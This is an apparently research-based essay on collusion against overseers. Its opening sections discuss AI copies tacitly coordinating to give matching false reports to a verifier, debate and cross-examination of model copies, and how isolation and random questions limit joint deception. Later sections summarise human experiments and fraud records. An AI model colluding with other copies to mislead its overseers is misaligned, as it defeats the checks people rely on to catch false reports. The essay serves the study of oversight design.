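The models' agreement was sometimes shallow, and more reasoning didn't improve it. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then picked the first item on the list, which the experimenters had shuffled. An overseer could disrupt this kind of agreement by giving each worker the options in a different order. But a shared hint can make agreement easier. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to choose as people from Nottingham would, they nearly always picked Saturday night from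 the five times of the week and scored 4.74, which means two randomly chosen answers matched about 95% of the time. AI workers usually share many of their instructions, which may accidentally give them such a hint.

These games are very different from deception, since the experimenters told the models to match and rewarded them for it. To collude in isolation, workers would also have to recognize a chance to mislead the overseer, prefer to take it, and expect their partners to do the same. The results show that copies could probably find the same lie if they wanted to, at least when there is an obvious one.

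But even perfect tacit coordination only gives copies a plan they share before the questions arrive, which Ana and Ben already had. Two copies may hold identical lists of colours without ever exchanging a message, but the verifier will still catch them at least 1 time in 12. To do better, they would have to know each other's questions, and they can't learn those from being alike. The objection to Drexler is therefore strong where one joint answer is enough, such as "no flaws found", and weak where the overseer can ask random questions whose answers constrain one another.

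For the first kind of task, isolating copies of a model may barely reduce the rate of joint false reports, so the overseer needs to use different models or do some checking itself.

### Cross-examining a copy

An overseer can also benefit from using copies of the same model. In a training method called debate, two AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a human judge who knows much less than they do picks the winner. The researcher Beth Barnes said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the debaters would probably be two copies of the same model.

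Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, tested debate between people, using physics puzzles that confused the judges. Dishonest debaters often got away with ambiguity. In one puzzle, an iceberg with an air bubble inside it floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but it doesn't follow that the tub overflows. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the amount displaced doesn't increase. The debater switched to whichever meaning helped answer the latest objection, and the honest debater had too little space to explain the trick.

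To solve this, the researchers let a debater question copies of the opponent, taken from the moment just after the opponent made the claim. These copies can't communicate and don't know which step the questioner will attack. If they all give the claim the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that fails under that meaning. If they contradict each other, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, this extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the same gain as from separating two provers.

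Similarity between the workers helps the overseer here. The proof relies on the two debaters being copies of each other, so the honest one knows how the other will answer and where the flaw is.

Human debaters are harder to copy than AI ones, so Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two. One debater's partner waits outside and later answers the same question as the debater, knowing only the earlier part of the debate. The opposing team wins if it can tell which answer came from the partner. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this, and their evidence that cross-examination works in practice came from a handful of examples. They had no solution for arguments so large that the honest debater knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. The method also needs an opponent who wants to win, since two debaters who had colluded would not ask each other the awkward questions.

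In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) studied neural networks that learn how to question untrusted provers, which are also neural networks. They compared several procedures in theory and in experiments on a toy graph problem and a task in which language models check code. A verifier that learns its own questions might eventually handle everyday work for which nobody can write complete rules. But its training would show only how well it does against the provers it trained against, while the bound of 1 in 12 holds against any separated pair, however clever.

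## Laboratory experiments with people

Two workers who care only about the money from a single job won't keep a promise to lie for each other under a good cross-check, because each earns more by breaking it. People in laboratory experiments often keep such promises anyway. To find out when they do, experimenters usually give two participants a chance to deceive whoever pays them, and vary what the two can say to each other or see each other do.

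Talk can help people lie together in at least three ways. They can agree on a story so that their reports match, they can learn that the other person is willing to lie, and they can feel obliged to keep a promise they have made. An overseer needs to know which of these applies because the remedies differ. For example, unpredictable questions make a shared story less useful, but they do little about two loyal colleagues who lie only by reporting that they found no flaws.

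The earlier audit example shows how confidence and obligation combine. Two workers who promise each other to call an easy job hard get 10 each if both keep the promise and nothing if both break it. If only one breaks it, that worker gets 12 and the other loses 15. Each worker does better by breaking the promise whatever the other does, so confidence in the colleague isn't enough to make a worker lie. Now suppose a worker would give up 5 rather than let down a colleague who has kept the promise. That outweighs the 2 gained by breaking it, so a worker who is sure of the colleague will lie. A worker who isn't sure risks losing 15, and will lie only if the chance that the colleague keeps the promise is at least 15/18, or about 83%.

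### Workers who inform on each other

*The Effects of Perceived Fairness and Communication on Honesty and Collusion* (Zhang, 2008) reports the experiment that comes closest to directly testing a link between workers. It used a scheme from economic theory in which workers can see what their colleagues do. The overseer checks the workers' reports against each other and gives a large reward to a worker who truthfully exposes a colleague. In theory, everyone then reports honestly. The experiment examined what happened when workers could communicate and when they thought the overseer was unfair.

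Communication made workers' reports less honest only when they saw the overseer as unfair. Workers who saw the overseer as fair also made fewer explicit attempts to collude. Talking gave workers the same chance to agree on a story under either kind of overseer, so that chance alone can't have been enough to make them lie. They also needed a motive, and the large reward for informing didn't offset it. But Zhang measured how honest the reports were, which isn't quite the same as counting lies that workers told jointly.

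In *Control in a Teamwork Environment*, Towry (2002) let all teammates write to each other and varied how strongly they felt like a team. The participants were 128 graduate business students in teams of two. Towry randomly assigned the students to two colour groups, then paired each with someone from the same group or the other one. The instructions either emphasized or downplayed the shared colour. Each teammate chose whether to work or shirk and could see what the other had done.

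Under one pay system, which Towry calls vertical, each teammate reported on the other, and their pay depended on the reports. Two who worked and truthfully said so earned 10 each. If both had shirked, a teammate's payoff was as follows:

| | The other reports "worked" | The other reports "shirked" |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate reports "worked" | 20 | 0 |
| Teammate reports "shirked" | 30 | 10 |

A teammate earns 10 more by telling the truth, whatever the other does. Two people who care only about their own pay will therefore inform on each other and, expecting this, will work. But if they both shirk and cover for each other, each earns twice as much as they would by working honestly.

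The other system, which Towry calls horizontal, puts the theory of mutual monitoring into practice. Pay depended on the team's output, and nobody made reports. In odd-numbered rounds, a teammate who shirked while the other worked could expect 14 instead of 10, and left the other with 4. In even-numbered rounds, a teammate's expected payoff depended only on the other's effort, and was 10 if the other worked and 0 if not. A worker whose teammate had shirked in an odd-numbered round could therefore punish the teammate by shirking in the next, without lowering their own expected payoff.

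A strong team identity made people work harder under the horizontal system and less hard under the vertical one. Towry found that this was partly because teammates who identified strongly with their team communicated more, and partly because they thought more about what they could earn as a pair. A randomly assigned colour is a much weaker tie than years in the same office, so the effect may well be larger at work.

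Towry also found that by the end of the experiment, people felt more like a team under the horizontal system than under the vertical one. Asking colleagues to inform on each other may gradually weaken the loyalty that makes them cover for each other, but the overseer may need some of that loyalty for the rest of their work.

Towry's results show that the same link can be harmless or harmful, depending on how the workers feel about each other and what the overseer pays them for. Because every team in the experiment could communicate, we can't tell from these results how much shirking the link itself caused.

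### Seeing whether a colleague keeps the pact

*Honor Among Thieves* (Evans, Moser and colleagues, 2016) studied promises more directly. Two managers knew a cost that the firm didn't, and each reported it separately. The contract gave each a reason to be honest, so conventional economic theory predicts that they would not collude. They could agree to misreport the cost, but the agreement was not binding. The experiment compared a closed environment with an open one, in which managers were more likely to observe what a colleague told senior executives.

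Managers kept their agreements and colluded successfully more often in the open environment, which left the firm worse off. They already knew the cost, so they could learn from a colleague's report only whether the colleague was keeping the agreement. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of Internal Reporting Openness on Managers' Collusion*, attributes the extra collusion to both managers keeping their agreements more often.

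A manager who sees that a colleague has lied as promised is in the same position as the worker in the audit example who is sure of the colleague. Telling the truth still pays more, so a manager who lies too can't be doing it for the money from this one report. Evans and colleagues explain the lie by trust and reciprocity. Openness removes the manager's doubt about the colleague, and the manager then lies to return the favour.

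Evans and colleagues took their results to be inconsistent with economic theory. Glover and Kim (2016), in *Discussion of Honor Among Thieves*, replied by sketching economic models that could explain them. The disagreement matters in practice because, if loyalty works like any other preference, the overseer can outbid it. In the audit example, raising the reward for exposing a lying colleague from 12 to 15 raises the gain from breaking the promise to 5, which exactly equals the value the worker places on not letting the colleague down. However, 15 is also the most the overseer can offer without tempting the workers to stage disagreements, so the reward could not outweigh even slightly stronger loyalty.

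Letting managers see each other's reports seems to affect collusion less when they deal with each other repeatedly. In *The Effects of Openness of Internal Reporting and Shared Interest* (Way, 2019), this openness alone increased collusion when managers met only once, but not over repeated periods. In repeated dealings, collusion was most common when managers could see each other's reports and also shared the gains with an employee who made no report. Perhaps managers who meet again soon learn whether a colleague kept their word, even without seeing the reports.

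Way also found that open reporting made managers feel less autonomous, and that they then cooperated less on a later task. Managers who had colluded successfully felt more autonomous and closer to their group, and they cooperated more. This extra cooperation could offset some of what the collusion cost the firm. If Towry is right about team identity, feeling closer to the group could also make the next collusion easier.

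These results suggest that when an overseer lets workers talk during the job, an easy precaution is to hide each report from the other workers until all the reports are in. A worker can still claim to have filed the agreed lie, but colleagues can't check the claim before filing their own reports.

### Finding a willing colleague

In a company, the hardest part of colluding may be first approaching a colleague, who might refuse or tell the boss. In *Finding partners in crime*, Maas and Yin (2021) studied how people choose whom to approach, using a game in which employees never talked and had only one way to collude, so they had no story to agree on. Any difference between the conditions had to come from what people knew about each other.

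The 104 participants played ten rounds in organizations of four, made up of two managers, each with one employee. A computer formed new organizations at random every round. Managers started with 1,000 points and employees with 800. Each manager also had a budget of 400 points and could either keep it or give half to their employee. Both employees then decided, without consulting each other, whether to try to collude. Trying cost an employee 600 points. If both tried, each employee received 800 points and each manager lost 800. An employee who tried therefore made a net gain of 200 points if the other also tried and lost 600 otherwise, so trying was worthwhile only for someone at least 75% confident that the other would try. Participants earned €14.50 on average for about 45 minutes.

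In half of the sessions, employees could see whether the other employee's manager had shared the budget. The table gives the share of employees who tried to collude.

| Who kept the whole budget | Other manager's choice hidden | Other manager's choice visible |
|---|---|---|
| Both managers | 50% | 85% |
| Only the employee's own manager | 45% | 39% |
| Only the other manager | 42% | 28% |
| Neither manager | 37% | 13% |

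Employees tried to collude about equally often in the two conditions, 45% of the time when the other manager's choice was hidden and 44% when it was visible. But both employees tried in 19% of organizations in the hidden condition and 29% in the visible one. If employees had tried independently at the 45% and 44% rates, both would have tried in about 21% and 19% of organizations. Seeing the other manager's choice helped willing employees try at the same time, though it didn't make employees more likely to try on average.

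When the other manager's choice was visible, most of the successful collusion came from organizations where both managers had kept the whole budget, giving both employees a grievance. The rates in the table imply that these 41 organizations, out of 140, accounted for at least 29 of the 40 agreements.

In the visible condition, sharing benefited a manager whose counterpart had kept everything. A manager who also kept everything faced an agreement at least 71% of the time, compared with at most 28% for one who shared. An agreement cost the manager 800 points, so sharing 200 points reduced the average loss from agreements by at least 340. If the other manager had shared, the reduction was at most 225 points, a net gain of no more than 25. Managers shared more often in the visible condition, in 48% of cases compared with 35%, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second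 half of the game.

The overall pattern, in which visibility encourages collusion against selfish managers and discourages it against generous ones, is statistically strong, but the separate comparisons behind it are borderline, with *p*-values from 0.07 to 0.11. Employees in this game only chose whether to take part in something that cost their managers money, and none of them made a false report.

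A second experiment did involve a false report, but a hypothetical one. Maas and Yin asked people recruited online to imagine being a team manager at a consulting firm with an unkind boss. The manager could get an easier target by padding an estimate of the hours a job would take, but only if a colleague named David agreed. Participants rated how likely they were to propose this on a scale from 1 to 7. The 362 people who passed the attention checks averaged 4.67 if they knew nothing about David's boss, 5.25 if they knew the boss was unkind, and 4.24 if they knew the boss was kind. The differences from the first group are modest, about a third and a quarter of a standard deviation, and one of them is no longer statistically significant if the 119 people who failed the checks are included.

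People who knew that David's boss was unkind thought David was more willing to collude and would be a more reliable partner, and these beliefs statistically accounted for the whole effect. For an overseer, this means that links between workers are risky even if workers use them only to gossip, because they may learn who would agree to a lie before anyone proposes one.

### Lying about dice

Psychologists have studied joint lying with simpler games. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Weisel and Shalvi had one player roll a die in private and report the number to a second player, who then also rolled in private and reported. If the two numbers matched, each player received that number in euros. Otherwise they got nothing.

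Honest pairs would report a match one time in six. These pairs reported one about 82% of the time, compared with about 55% for people who made both rolls and both reports alone. Assuming nobody hid a real match, the pairs falsely reported a match about 78% of the time when their rolls differed, and people working alone did so about 46% of the time.

The first player could communicate only by reporting a number, but that could reveal a lot. Someone who reports one six after another is almost certainly lying, and is in effect inviting the second player to lie too. The reported number also makes the lies easy to coordinate, since the second player only has to repeat it. And because an honest answer from the second player usually costs the first one money, the second may feel some obligation to match. The game therefore produces a lot of joint lying without showing which effect is responsible.

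It also doesn't measure what the link adds, because it compares a linked pair with one person rather than with two isolated people. Two people in isolation could both write "six" every time, but without the first player's report, neither would know whether the other was willing.

Weisel and Shalvi found that players lied less when their payoffs were no longer aligned, and that it made almost no difference which player's incentives were changed. An overseer may therefore be able to disrupt a pair by changing only one worker's pay. This is similar to Demski and Sappington's proposal to make honesty the best choice for just one of two managers.

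Free conversation greatly increases lying even when people have nothing to coordinate. In *I Lie? We Lie! Why?*, Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2018) showed participants a die roll on a screen, so the experimenters knew who lied. Participants reported the roll first alone and then as members of a group that could chat. They lied much more in the group, and the increase was about the same whether or not their lies benefited the other members.

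Obligation is unlikely to be the main cause, because people lied more even when their lies did nothing for the others. The need for a matching story can't explain the increase either, since it didn't depend on group members having a common payoff. Kocher and colleagues attributed it mainly to the conversation itself. Group members gave each other more arguments for lying than for honesty, and changed their beliefs about how many people follow the norm of honesty. Of the three effects, this best fits learning that others will lie, though people also seem to have learned that lying was acceptable.

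People may also lie for colleagues who haven't asked them to. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) found that managers padded their budget reports more when other employees, who made no reports themselves, shared the benefit. Church and colleagues propose that sharing makes a lie easier to justify. If so, some apparent loyalty to a partner requires no promise or link, and isolating the workers wouldn't remove it.

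*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib et al., 2021) combined results from 10,923 participants who made 87,771 decisions in 21 different tasks. People lied together more when the stakes were higher and when no third party suffered from the lie. In repeated games, they lied more if their partners did, and lying increased as the game went on. Lying was also more common in laboratories than in the field, so it would be a mistake to apply a laboratory figure like 82% directly to an office. In many of these games, the lie takes money only from a researcher's budget, and people probably feel less bad about that than about cheating an employer they know.

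### What people say, and who hears it

Some experiments on collusion that involves no false reports help explain which kinds of talk matter. Cooper and Kühn (2009) had participants play a simple collusion game and varied what they could say beforehand. When players could send only limited messages and could not say what they would do if the other cheated, collusion rose at first and then collapsed. When they could chat freely, collusion declined at first but recovered over time. Explicit threats to punish cheating were by far the most important factor.

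To keep collusion going, players therefore had to agree both on what to do and on what would happen to anyone who broke the agreement. This fits repeated-game theory, and it suggests that an overseer who can read workers' messages should look for threats as well as shared stories. Restricting messages to facts about the task might also be safer than allowing free conversation, but people can hide quite a lot in a restricted message if they have time to work out a code.

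Who is left out of the conversation also matters. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2018), in *Talking Behind Your Back*, studied teams of three in which only two members could talk to each other. The two colluded to take a larger share of the profits, and the third responded by working less. When the experimenters let the pair contact the third member as well, cooperation recovered and the shares became fairer. But the pair kept talking privately and sometimes used the new channel to trick the third member.

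The excluded member was a teammate, not an overseer, and the dispute was over shares of profit. Still, an overseer who asks two linked workers to keep it informed is in a similar position. A second channel that includes the overseer lets honest workers be open, but the others can still discuss privately what to say in it.

### Separating the effects of talk

Maas and Yin's first experiment gives the clearest evidence on the effect of learning whether a colleague will join in, because the employees could neither agree on a story nor make promises. Kocher and colleagues come close to ruling out the other two effects by showing that people lied more even when they had no common payoff. Evans and colleagues let managers make agreements in both environments, so the ability to agree on a story can't explain the difference between them. But openness both makes a manager more confident in the colleague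 and gives the manager something to reciprocate, so their comparison can't separate confidence from obligation.

A fuller test would start with isolated pairs, to measure how often both partners deceive when nothing links them. The experimenter could show some pairs a ready-made false story without letting them communicate, to see what a shared story adds. Other pairs could be told truthfully how often their partner had lied in earlier games, again without any contact. A last group could receive both the story and this information and then exchange promises, so any further increase in joint deception would come from the promises. Experimenters can set up these conditions quite easily with AI agents, because they control exactly what each agent reads.

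### Changing partners

If people keep a pact because they expect to meet again, the obvious remedy is to separate them after a short time, as Tirole suggested for supervisors. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (Abbink, 2004) tested this in a bribery game. A firm could offer an official money, and the official could then make a decision that helped the firm but was inefficient overall. In one version the same two people played together throughout, and in the other everyone got a new partner each round.

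When participants were paired with new partners, bribes fell by almost half and inefficient decisions caused by bribery fell by two thirds. This is a large effect for a measure that doesn't require the overseer to watch anyone or pay rewards. But much bribery remained even between people who would not deal with each other again, which fits Evans and colleagues' finding that people keep promises they could profit from breaking.

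The experiment concerns bribes between a firm and an official, so it's only indirect evidence about colleagues who file false reports. It also tests an extreme kind of rotation, with a new partner every round. Staff who are moved every three years still have time to build up trust. If an employer moved them after every task, they would lose much of what they learn by working together. The experiment doesn't capture that loss, because the game is the same every round and a new partner needs no training.

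## Field evidence from workplaces and fraud records

Colleagues may cover for each other for years with their jobs at stake, and usually nobody outside the group knows how often they do it. This makes workplace collusion harder to measure than collusion in a laboratory, where two strangers collude for an hour over a few euros and the experimenter can often work out how much they lied. Some researchers have therefore watched a group from inside the workplace or read investigators' files years later. Others have looked for cases where something changed who worked together or how they were paid, and measured what happened next.

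### The Bank Wiring Observation Room

In the early 1930s, researchers at Western Electric's Hawthorne Works near Chicago observed a team of workers who wired telephone equipment, after moving them to a separate room. Roethlisberger and Dickson described the results in *Management and the Worker* (1939). The team included wiremen, solderers and inspectors, who shared an idea of a proper day's work that was lower than management wanted, according to the Talking About Organizations podcast episode *Management & the Worker*. OpenStax, a textbook publisher, gives the workers' standard as 6,000 to 6,600 connections a day. Workers shunned colleagues who did more, or hit them on the arm.

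The men also smoothed their reported output. After a fast day they kept some finished work in reserve and reported it on a slow one. The company made allowances for time lost to stoppages that weren't the men's fault, and the men exaggerated that time. Management saw a steady record and had no easy way to tell how much more the men could do. The researchers knew the record was inaccurate because they made their own counts.

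The group had rules against doing too much work, doing too little, and telling a supervisor anything that might get a colleague into trouble. The group also expected inspectors not to act like inspectors. The inspectors may have gone along with this because they spent all day in the same room as the men whose work they checked.

The men's pay depended on what the whole group produced. In theory, workers on team pay who can see each other's effort should push each other to work harder. These men did push the slowest to do more, but they also held back the fastest. They said management would cut the rate if output rose. If they produced 10% more and the company then cut the rate by 10%, they would earn 1% less for more work. So team pay may not work if workers think the overseer will use good results against them. However, Roethlisberger and Dickson noted that none of the men had experienced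 such a cut, so the limit on output may have had as much to do with belonging to the group as with money.

OpenStax quotes the sociologist George Homans, who compared these men with workers who assembled relays in another Hawthorne test room. The relay assemblers also formed a close group, but they cooperated with management and their output rose steadily, so close ties between workers don't always reduce output. We can't tell from this comparison why the two groups behaved differently, because the rooms differed in pay and supervision, among other things.

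### Surprise inspections that surprised nobody

The sociologist Melville Dalton worked at a factory he calls "Milo" in *Men Who Manage* (1959). *Un caso de presión en mantenimiento*, a Spanish teaching summary of one of the book's cases, describes how Milo's managers competed for the maintenance department's services. The more forceful managers got more than their share, while the others' orders piled up. The factory then set up a new department to control maintenance work impartially, and put it in a separate building so that nobody could pressure its staff.

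Separation worked at first, and the weaker managers began to clear their backlogs. But the forceful managers complained that the new department was bureaucratic, slowed production and relied on bad estimates, and the factory eventually abolished the department. An overseer who isolates some workers to protect their judgement may face pressure from everyone who benefited from the old arrangement.

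Head office then heard about the problem and decided to control purchases of spare parts. It asked for a list of all parts worth $500 or more and created two posts at the factory to run the programme. To make the change easier to accept, it invited Milo's top managers to suggest candidates. They suggested two people whom the factory regarded as mediocre, and head office appointed them.

Head office also sent people to make surprise inspections of the parts. The two new officials always made sure the storeroom staff knew beforehand. As a result, the lists that Milo submitted matched or nearly matched what the inspectors found. Managers who had been fighting each other over maintenance now cooperated to keep head office out.

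In effect, head office was checking a written list against a physical count. The two were supposed to be independent, but the people who prepared the list also learned when the count would happen. An interactive proof has the same weakness if the provers learn the questions in advance. Head office could easily have fixed this by keeping the count dates secret from everyone at Milo, including its own two officials. Milo already had auditors who reported directly to head office, as Dalton explains in another chapter, but this formal arrangement did not prevent the problem.

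It is unclear how much this harmed the company. The reports were not entirely accurate, but head office could still use them for planning. Dalton (1955), in *Managing the Managers*, an earlier article on the same case, described the outcome as a "working adjustment" between official orders and the informal groups that evaded or modified them. The managers didn't need an elaborate pact, because they all wanted more freedom from head office and the two officials had got their jobs on the recommendation of the people they were meant to control.

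### Soviet managers and the plan

Soviet planners set targets for every factory and farm. A director who missed a monthly target by 1% could lose a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary. Many directors hid shortfalls by reporting fictional output, which Russians called *pripiski*, or "add-ons". *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) uses records from formerly closed archives to study how they did it. The records cover 59 trials from a crackdown in 1946 and 1947, and 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 that Communist Party investigators considered proven.

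Planners had a cross-check on these reports, because one factory's output was usually another's supplies. A buyer would notice straight away if a supplier reported goods that didn't exist, so a supplier who wanted to lie usually needed the buyer to keep quiet. Harrison found that such collusion was normal. The average trial had three defendants, and the average party investigation involved five offenders.

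In the simplest arrangement, the buyer waited. In August 1943, a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its monthly target, although it didn't finish the work until 15 September. It therefore fell behind in September too, and on the last day of the month it still had 44% of the target to meet. The provincial party secretary told the factory's director to catch up by 5 October instead of exposing the factory. On 2 October the factory reported that it had met the target, but it didn't do so until 15 October. Meanwhile the minister congratulated it on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers knew the factory hadn't earned the prize and began to grumble, which is probably how the scheme was discovered.

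In other schemes, the buyer also benefited from the false report. In Ovruch, Ukraine, local leaders and farm managers agreed in November 1960 to record the sale of 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms would supposedly store until spring. The state procurement office paid the farms 340 rubles a ton. There were no potatoes in spring, so the farms bought them back on paper at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. The records showed that the farms had met their target and that the office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the planned profit. But the farms had lost 720,000 rubles, and people in the industrial east of the country went without the potatoes.

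In a third kind of scheme, farms bought goods from shops and sold them back to the state. In 1958, officials in one rural district told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and send people to buy dairy products from shops in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold these to the state as their own produce.

People kept quiet for several reasons. Managers shared their bonuses with their teams, so the teams also gained from the lie. Almost everyone had broken some rule to get their work done, so anyone who informed on a colleague might be exposed in turn. Those who did inform usually suffered for it, because the people they accused worked beside them and the authorities were far away. The local officials who supervised the managers also needed good results to report and often helped, so horizontal collusion between suppliers and buyers came with vertical collusion between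 managers and officials.

The people at the top did not always want to know the truth either. During the 1946–47 crackdown, courts punished fraud more severely when it involved conspiracy. Harrison found that each additional defendant added about five months to the average sentence and more than a year to the longest one, after allowing for the size of the fraud and some other differences. In normal times, however, party investigators settled four out of five proven cases with a job transfer or something milder, such as a reprimand. Experienced managers were scarce, and punishing them for missing an impossible target would have meant admitting that the target was wrong.

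Harrison also links the lying to the strength of the bonuses. In a 2009 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, 6.6% of companies whose senior executives had no performance pay reported accounting fraud, compared with 15.5% of those where performance pay made up more than half of executives' income. The companies may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the idea that people lie more when they gain more from a good report.

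Soviet managers also seem to have worried, like the Hawthorne workers, about doing too well. Across the 16 cases where the files give the figure, the median false report claimed 100.9% of the target, even though the state paid generously for exceeding it. A manager who claimed much more could expect a higher target next time. Planners could have treated so many results just above 100% as a possible sign of false reporting. When honest workers' output varies from month to month, reports that hardly vary are a reason to look more closely.

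### Fruit pickers who could see each other

Watching one group or reading old files can show how people collude, but not how much they would have colluded without contact. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) came closer to measuring that. It studied pickers on a British fruit farm that changed its pay scheme during the season. At first the farm used relative pay, which depended on how much each worker picked compared with the field's average that day. It later switched to piece rates, so a picker's pay no longer depended on what anyone else did.

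Suppose 40 people on relative pay pick equal amounts of fruit and earn 50 each. If one of them picks 10% more, the average rises by 0.25%. That person's pay rises to about 54.86, while each of the other 39 loses about 0.12. Total pay stays at 2,000 however much they pick, so the pickers have the same reason to slow down together as Ana and Ben did.

Pickers were at least 50% more productive under piece rates, when they were paid for their own fruit, than under relative pay. Under relative pay, they held back more when they worked alongside friends, but friendships made no difference under piece rates. They still didn't slow down as much as a group that cared only about its joint income would have. Bandiera and colleagues concluded that the pickers only partly took into account what their effort cost others.

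The farm also grew a fruit on bushes tall and dense enough to hide pickers from each other, and relative pay did not reduce productivity for that fruit. Kindness alone does not easily explain this, since people who slowed down purely for their friends' sake would have done so even when hidden. The pickers apparently held back only when they could see each other's pace. That fits the theory of repeated dealings and the experiments in which managers colluded more when they could see whether a colleague had kept a promise.

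Pickers who can see each other have a lateral link. The tall bushes blocked their view, which gave the study a comparison group without that link, something most field studies lack. The comparison is imperfect because the farm changed the pay scheme only once, in one direction, and the two kinds of fruit differ in more than how well people can see over the plants. The farm weighed the fruit, so the pickers made no false reports, but they did conceal how fast they could work.

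The farm solved the problem by switching from relative pay to piece rates, and the pickers could still talk to each other. But relative pay had adjusted automatically when a field was poor. With piece rates, managers need to judge how hard each field is to pick and set the rate accordingly.

### Misconduct among financial advisers

Misconduct tends to cluster in certain offices. This may be because colleagues influence each other, because dishonest people choose to work together, or because a whole office has a careless manager. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, used mergers between American financial advisory firms to separate these explanations.

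Suppose two firms with branches in Atlanta and Boston merge and combine their offices in each city. If the first firm's Atlanta advisers have a record of misconduct and its Boston advisers don't, only the second firm's Atlanta advisers gain colleagues with such a record. Comparing them with the second firm's Boston advisers controls for anything that affects the whole firm, because both groups came from the same firm and went through the same merger. The advisers didn't choose their new colleagues, and the study counted only what those colleagues had done before the merger.

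Financial advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct after a merger if their new colleagues had a history of it. Misconduct here means substantiated customer complaints, for instance about unauthorized trades or unsuitable investments.

A 2015 working-paper version of *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham) gives more detail on 483 mergers, with an estimate of 38%. The table shows the share of advisers with clean records who committed misconduct in the three years after a merger, before statistical adjustment.

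| Misconduct rate in the adviser's original branch | New colleagues' past rate low | New colleagues' past rate high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.51% | 2.42% |
| High | 1.99% | 2.41% |

Misconduct is rare, so a 37% increase on the 1.51% in the first row means only about one extra offender for every 180 advisers over three years. The raw gap is also smaller for advisers whose original colleagues had a high rate, perhaps because these advisers had less left to learn.

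The working paper tests several other explanations. The researchers randomly assigned advisers to branches within the merged firms 5,000 times, and none of the results came close to the real one. The effect was about the same for advisers from the buying firm and the acquired firm, so weak controls at one of them are less likely to explain it. The effect also held when the researchers compared branches of the same firm in the same county.

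Supervisors with records of misconduct had no statistically significant effect of their own once the analysis accounted for other colleagues' records. But the estimate for supervisors is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the colleagues', so it doesn't establish that colleagues influence advisers more than supervisors do. The colleagues' effect appeared stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, though the evidence for that is weaker.

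Dimmock and colleagues suggest that advisers may learn from each other how to commit misconduct and avoid detection, or may pick up a branch's norms. Research Live's *Viral actions* reports a "social multiplier" of 1.59, meaning each case leads to about 0.59 more through colleagues' influence. By that estimate, an overseer who prevents one case avoids more harm than that case alone would do.

However, these advisers weren't necessarily colluding, since one adviser can learn a trick from another and use it alone. The study also compares advisers who gained colleagues with a history of misconduct to advisers who gained colleagues without one. All of them gained new links, so the comparison can't show whether more links increase misconduct overall. It's better evidence about whom to link. An overseer who joins two teams should check both teams' records first and shouldn't assume that the honest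 team will reform the other.

The study may also overstate how much colleagues influence each other. If customers or regulators watch a branch more closely once it takes in people with a record, they may find misconduct there that they would have missed elsewhere, and the study's design would count this as influence.

### Losses by number of perpetrators

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks its members about cases they have investigated in which people defrauded their own employers. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more acted together, almost six times as much.

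Collusion may explain this gap, since several people together can defeat controls that would stop one. For example, a company may require one employee to order goods and another to approve the payment, which protects it only if the two don't cooperate. The gap could also arise because a large fraud may need more people to carry it out, just as a large honest project does. And if the typical group had six members, the loss per person would be about the same as for someone acting alone.

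Seniority may also explain part of why frauds by groups are larger. ACFE found a median loss of $475,000 when the perpetrator was an owner or executive, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. If executives are more likely to have accomplices, perhaps because they can give them orders, frauds by groups would be larger even if the accomplices added nothing. Median losses also rise with tenure, from $50,000 for perpetrators with less than a year at the organization to $200,000 for those with more than ten years, but this rise may not come from collusion either. Long service gives people time to build trust with colleagues, as Tirole feared, but it also tends to bring promotion and access to more money.

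Finally, investigators can report only the frauds they find. Suppose there are 100 frauds by individuals and 100 by groups, and in each set 60 cost $50,000 and 40 cost $300,000. Investigators find a fifth of the individual frauds of each size. They find a fifth of the $300,000 group frauds but only a tenth of the $50,000 ones, because colleagues can easily cover for each other when little money is missing.

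| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds of $50,000 found | 12 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Frauds of $300,000 found | 8 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Median loss among frauds found | $50,000 | $300,000 |

In this example, the recorded median for groups is six times as high, although groups and individuals steal the same amounts. Real differences in detection may well be smaller, or in the opposite direction. A company that has just discovered a fraud can use the ACFE figures to judge how bad it might be, but it can't use them to work out how much it would save by keeping its employees apart.

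### The cases nobody found

The same selection bias affects every study that starts from detected cases. If groups that communicate are better at hiding what they do, a collection of detected cases will make communication look less important than it is. It will also overrepresent clumsy schemes and schemes that someone had a reason to expose. In the Soviet files, for instance, all the cases of managers who relied on hidden reserves were detected because an insider complained about something else the manager was doing wrong.

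Harrison estimated how many small lies are missing from the files. Interviews with former Soviet officials suggested that small lies were everywhere and large ones rare, but the files contain mostly large ones, averaging between a fifth and a quarter of the target where the size is known. Harrison compared this with surveys of scientists, in which 2% admitted to making up data and 34% to lesser offences. If the ratio of minor to major frauds was anywhere near as high among Soviet managers, there must have been at least a hundred times as many minor frauds as the files record. Surveys of scientists are weak evidence about Soviet farm managers, so the exact multiple doesn't mean much, but the files clearly miss most of the small lies.

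Harrison argued that a conspiracy can be too small to include everyone who might notice it, such as the buyer or a superior, or so large that somebody eventually talks. Medium-sized groups would then be the best hidden, and should be underrepresented among detected cases. Among the trials, 37 had one or two defendants, only six had three to five, and five had between six and twelve.

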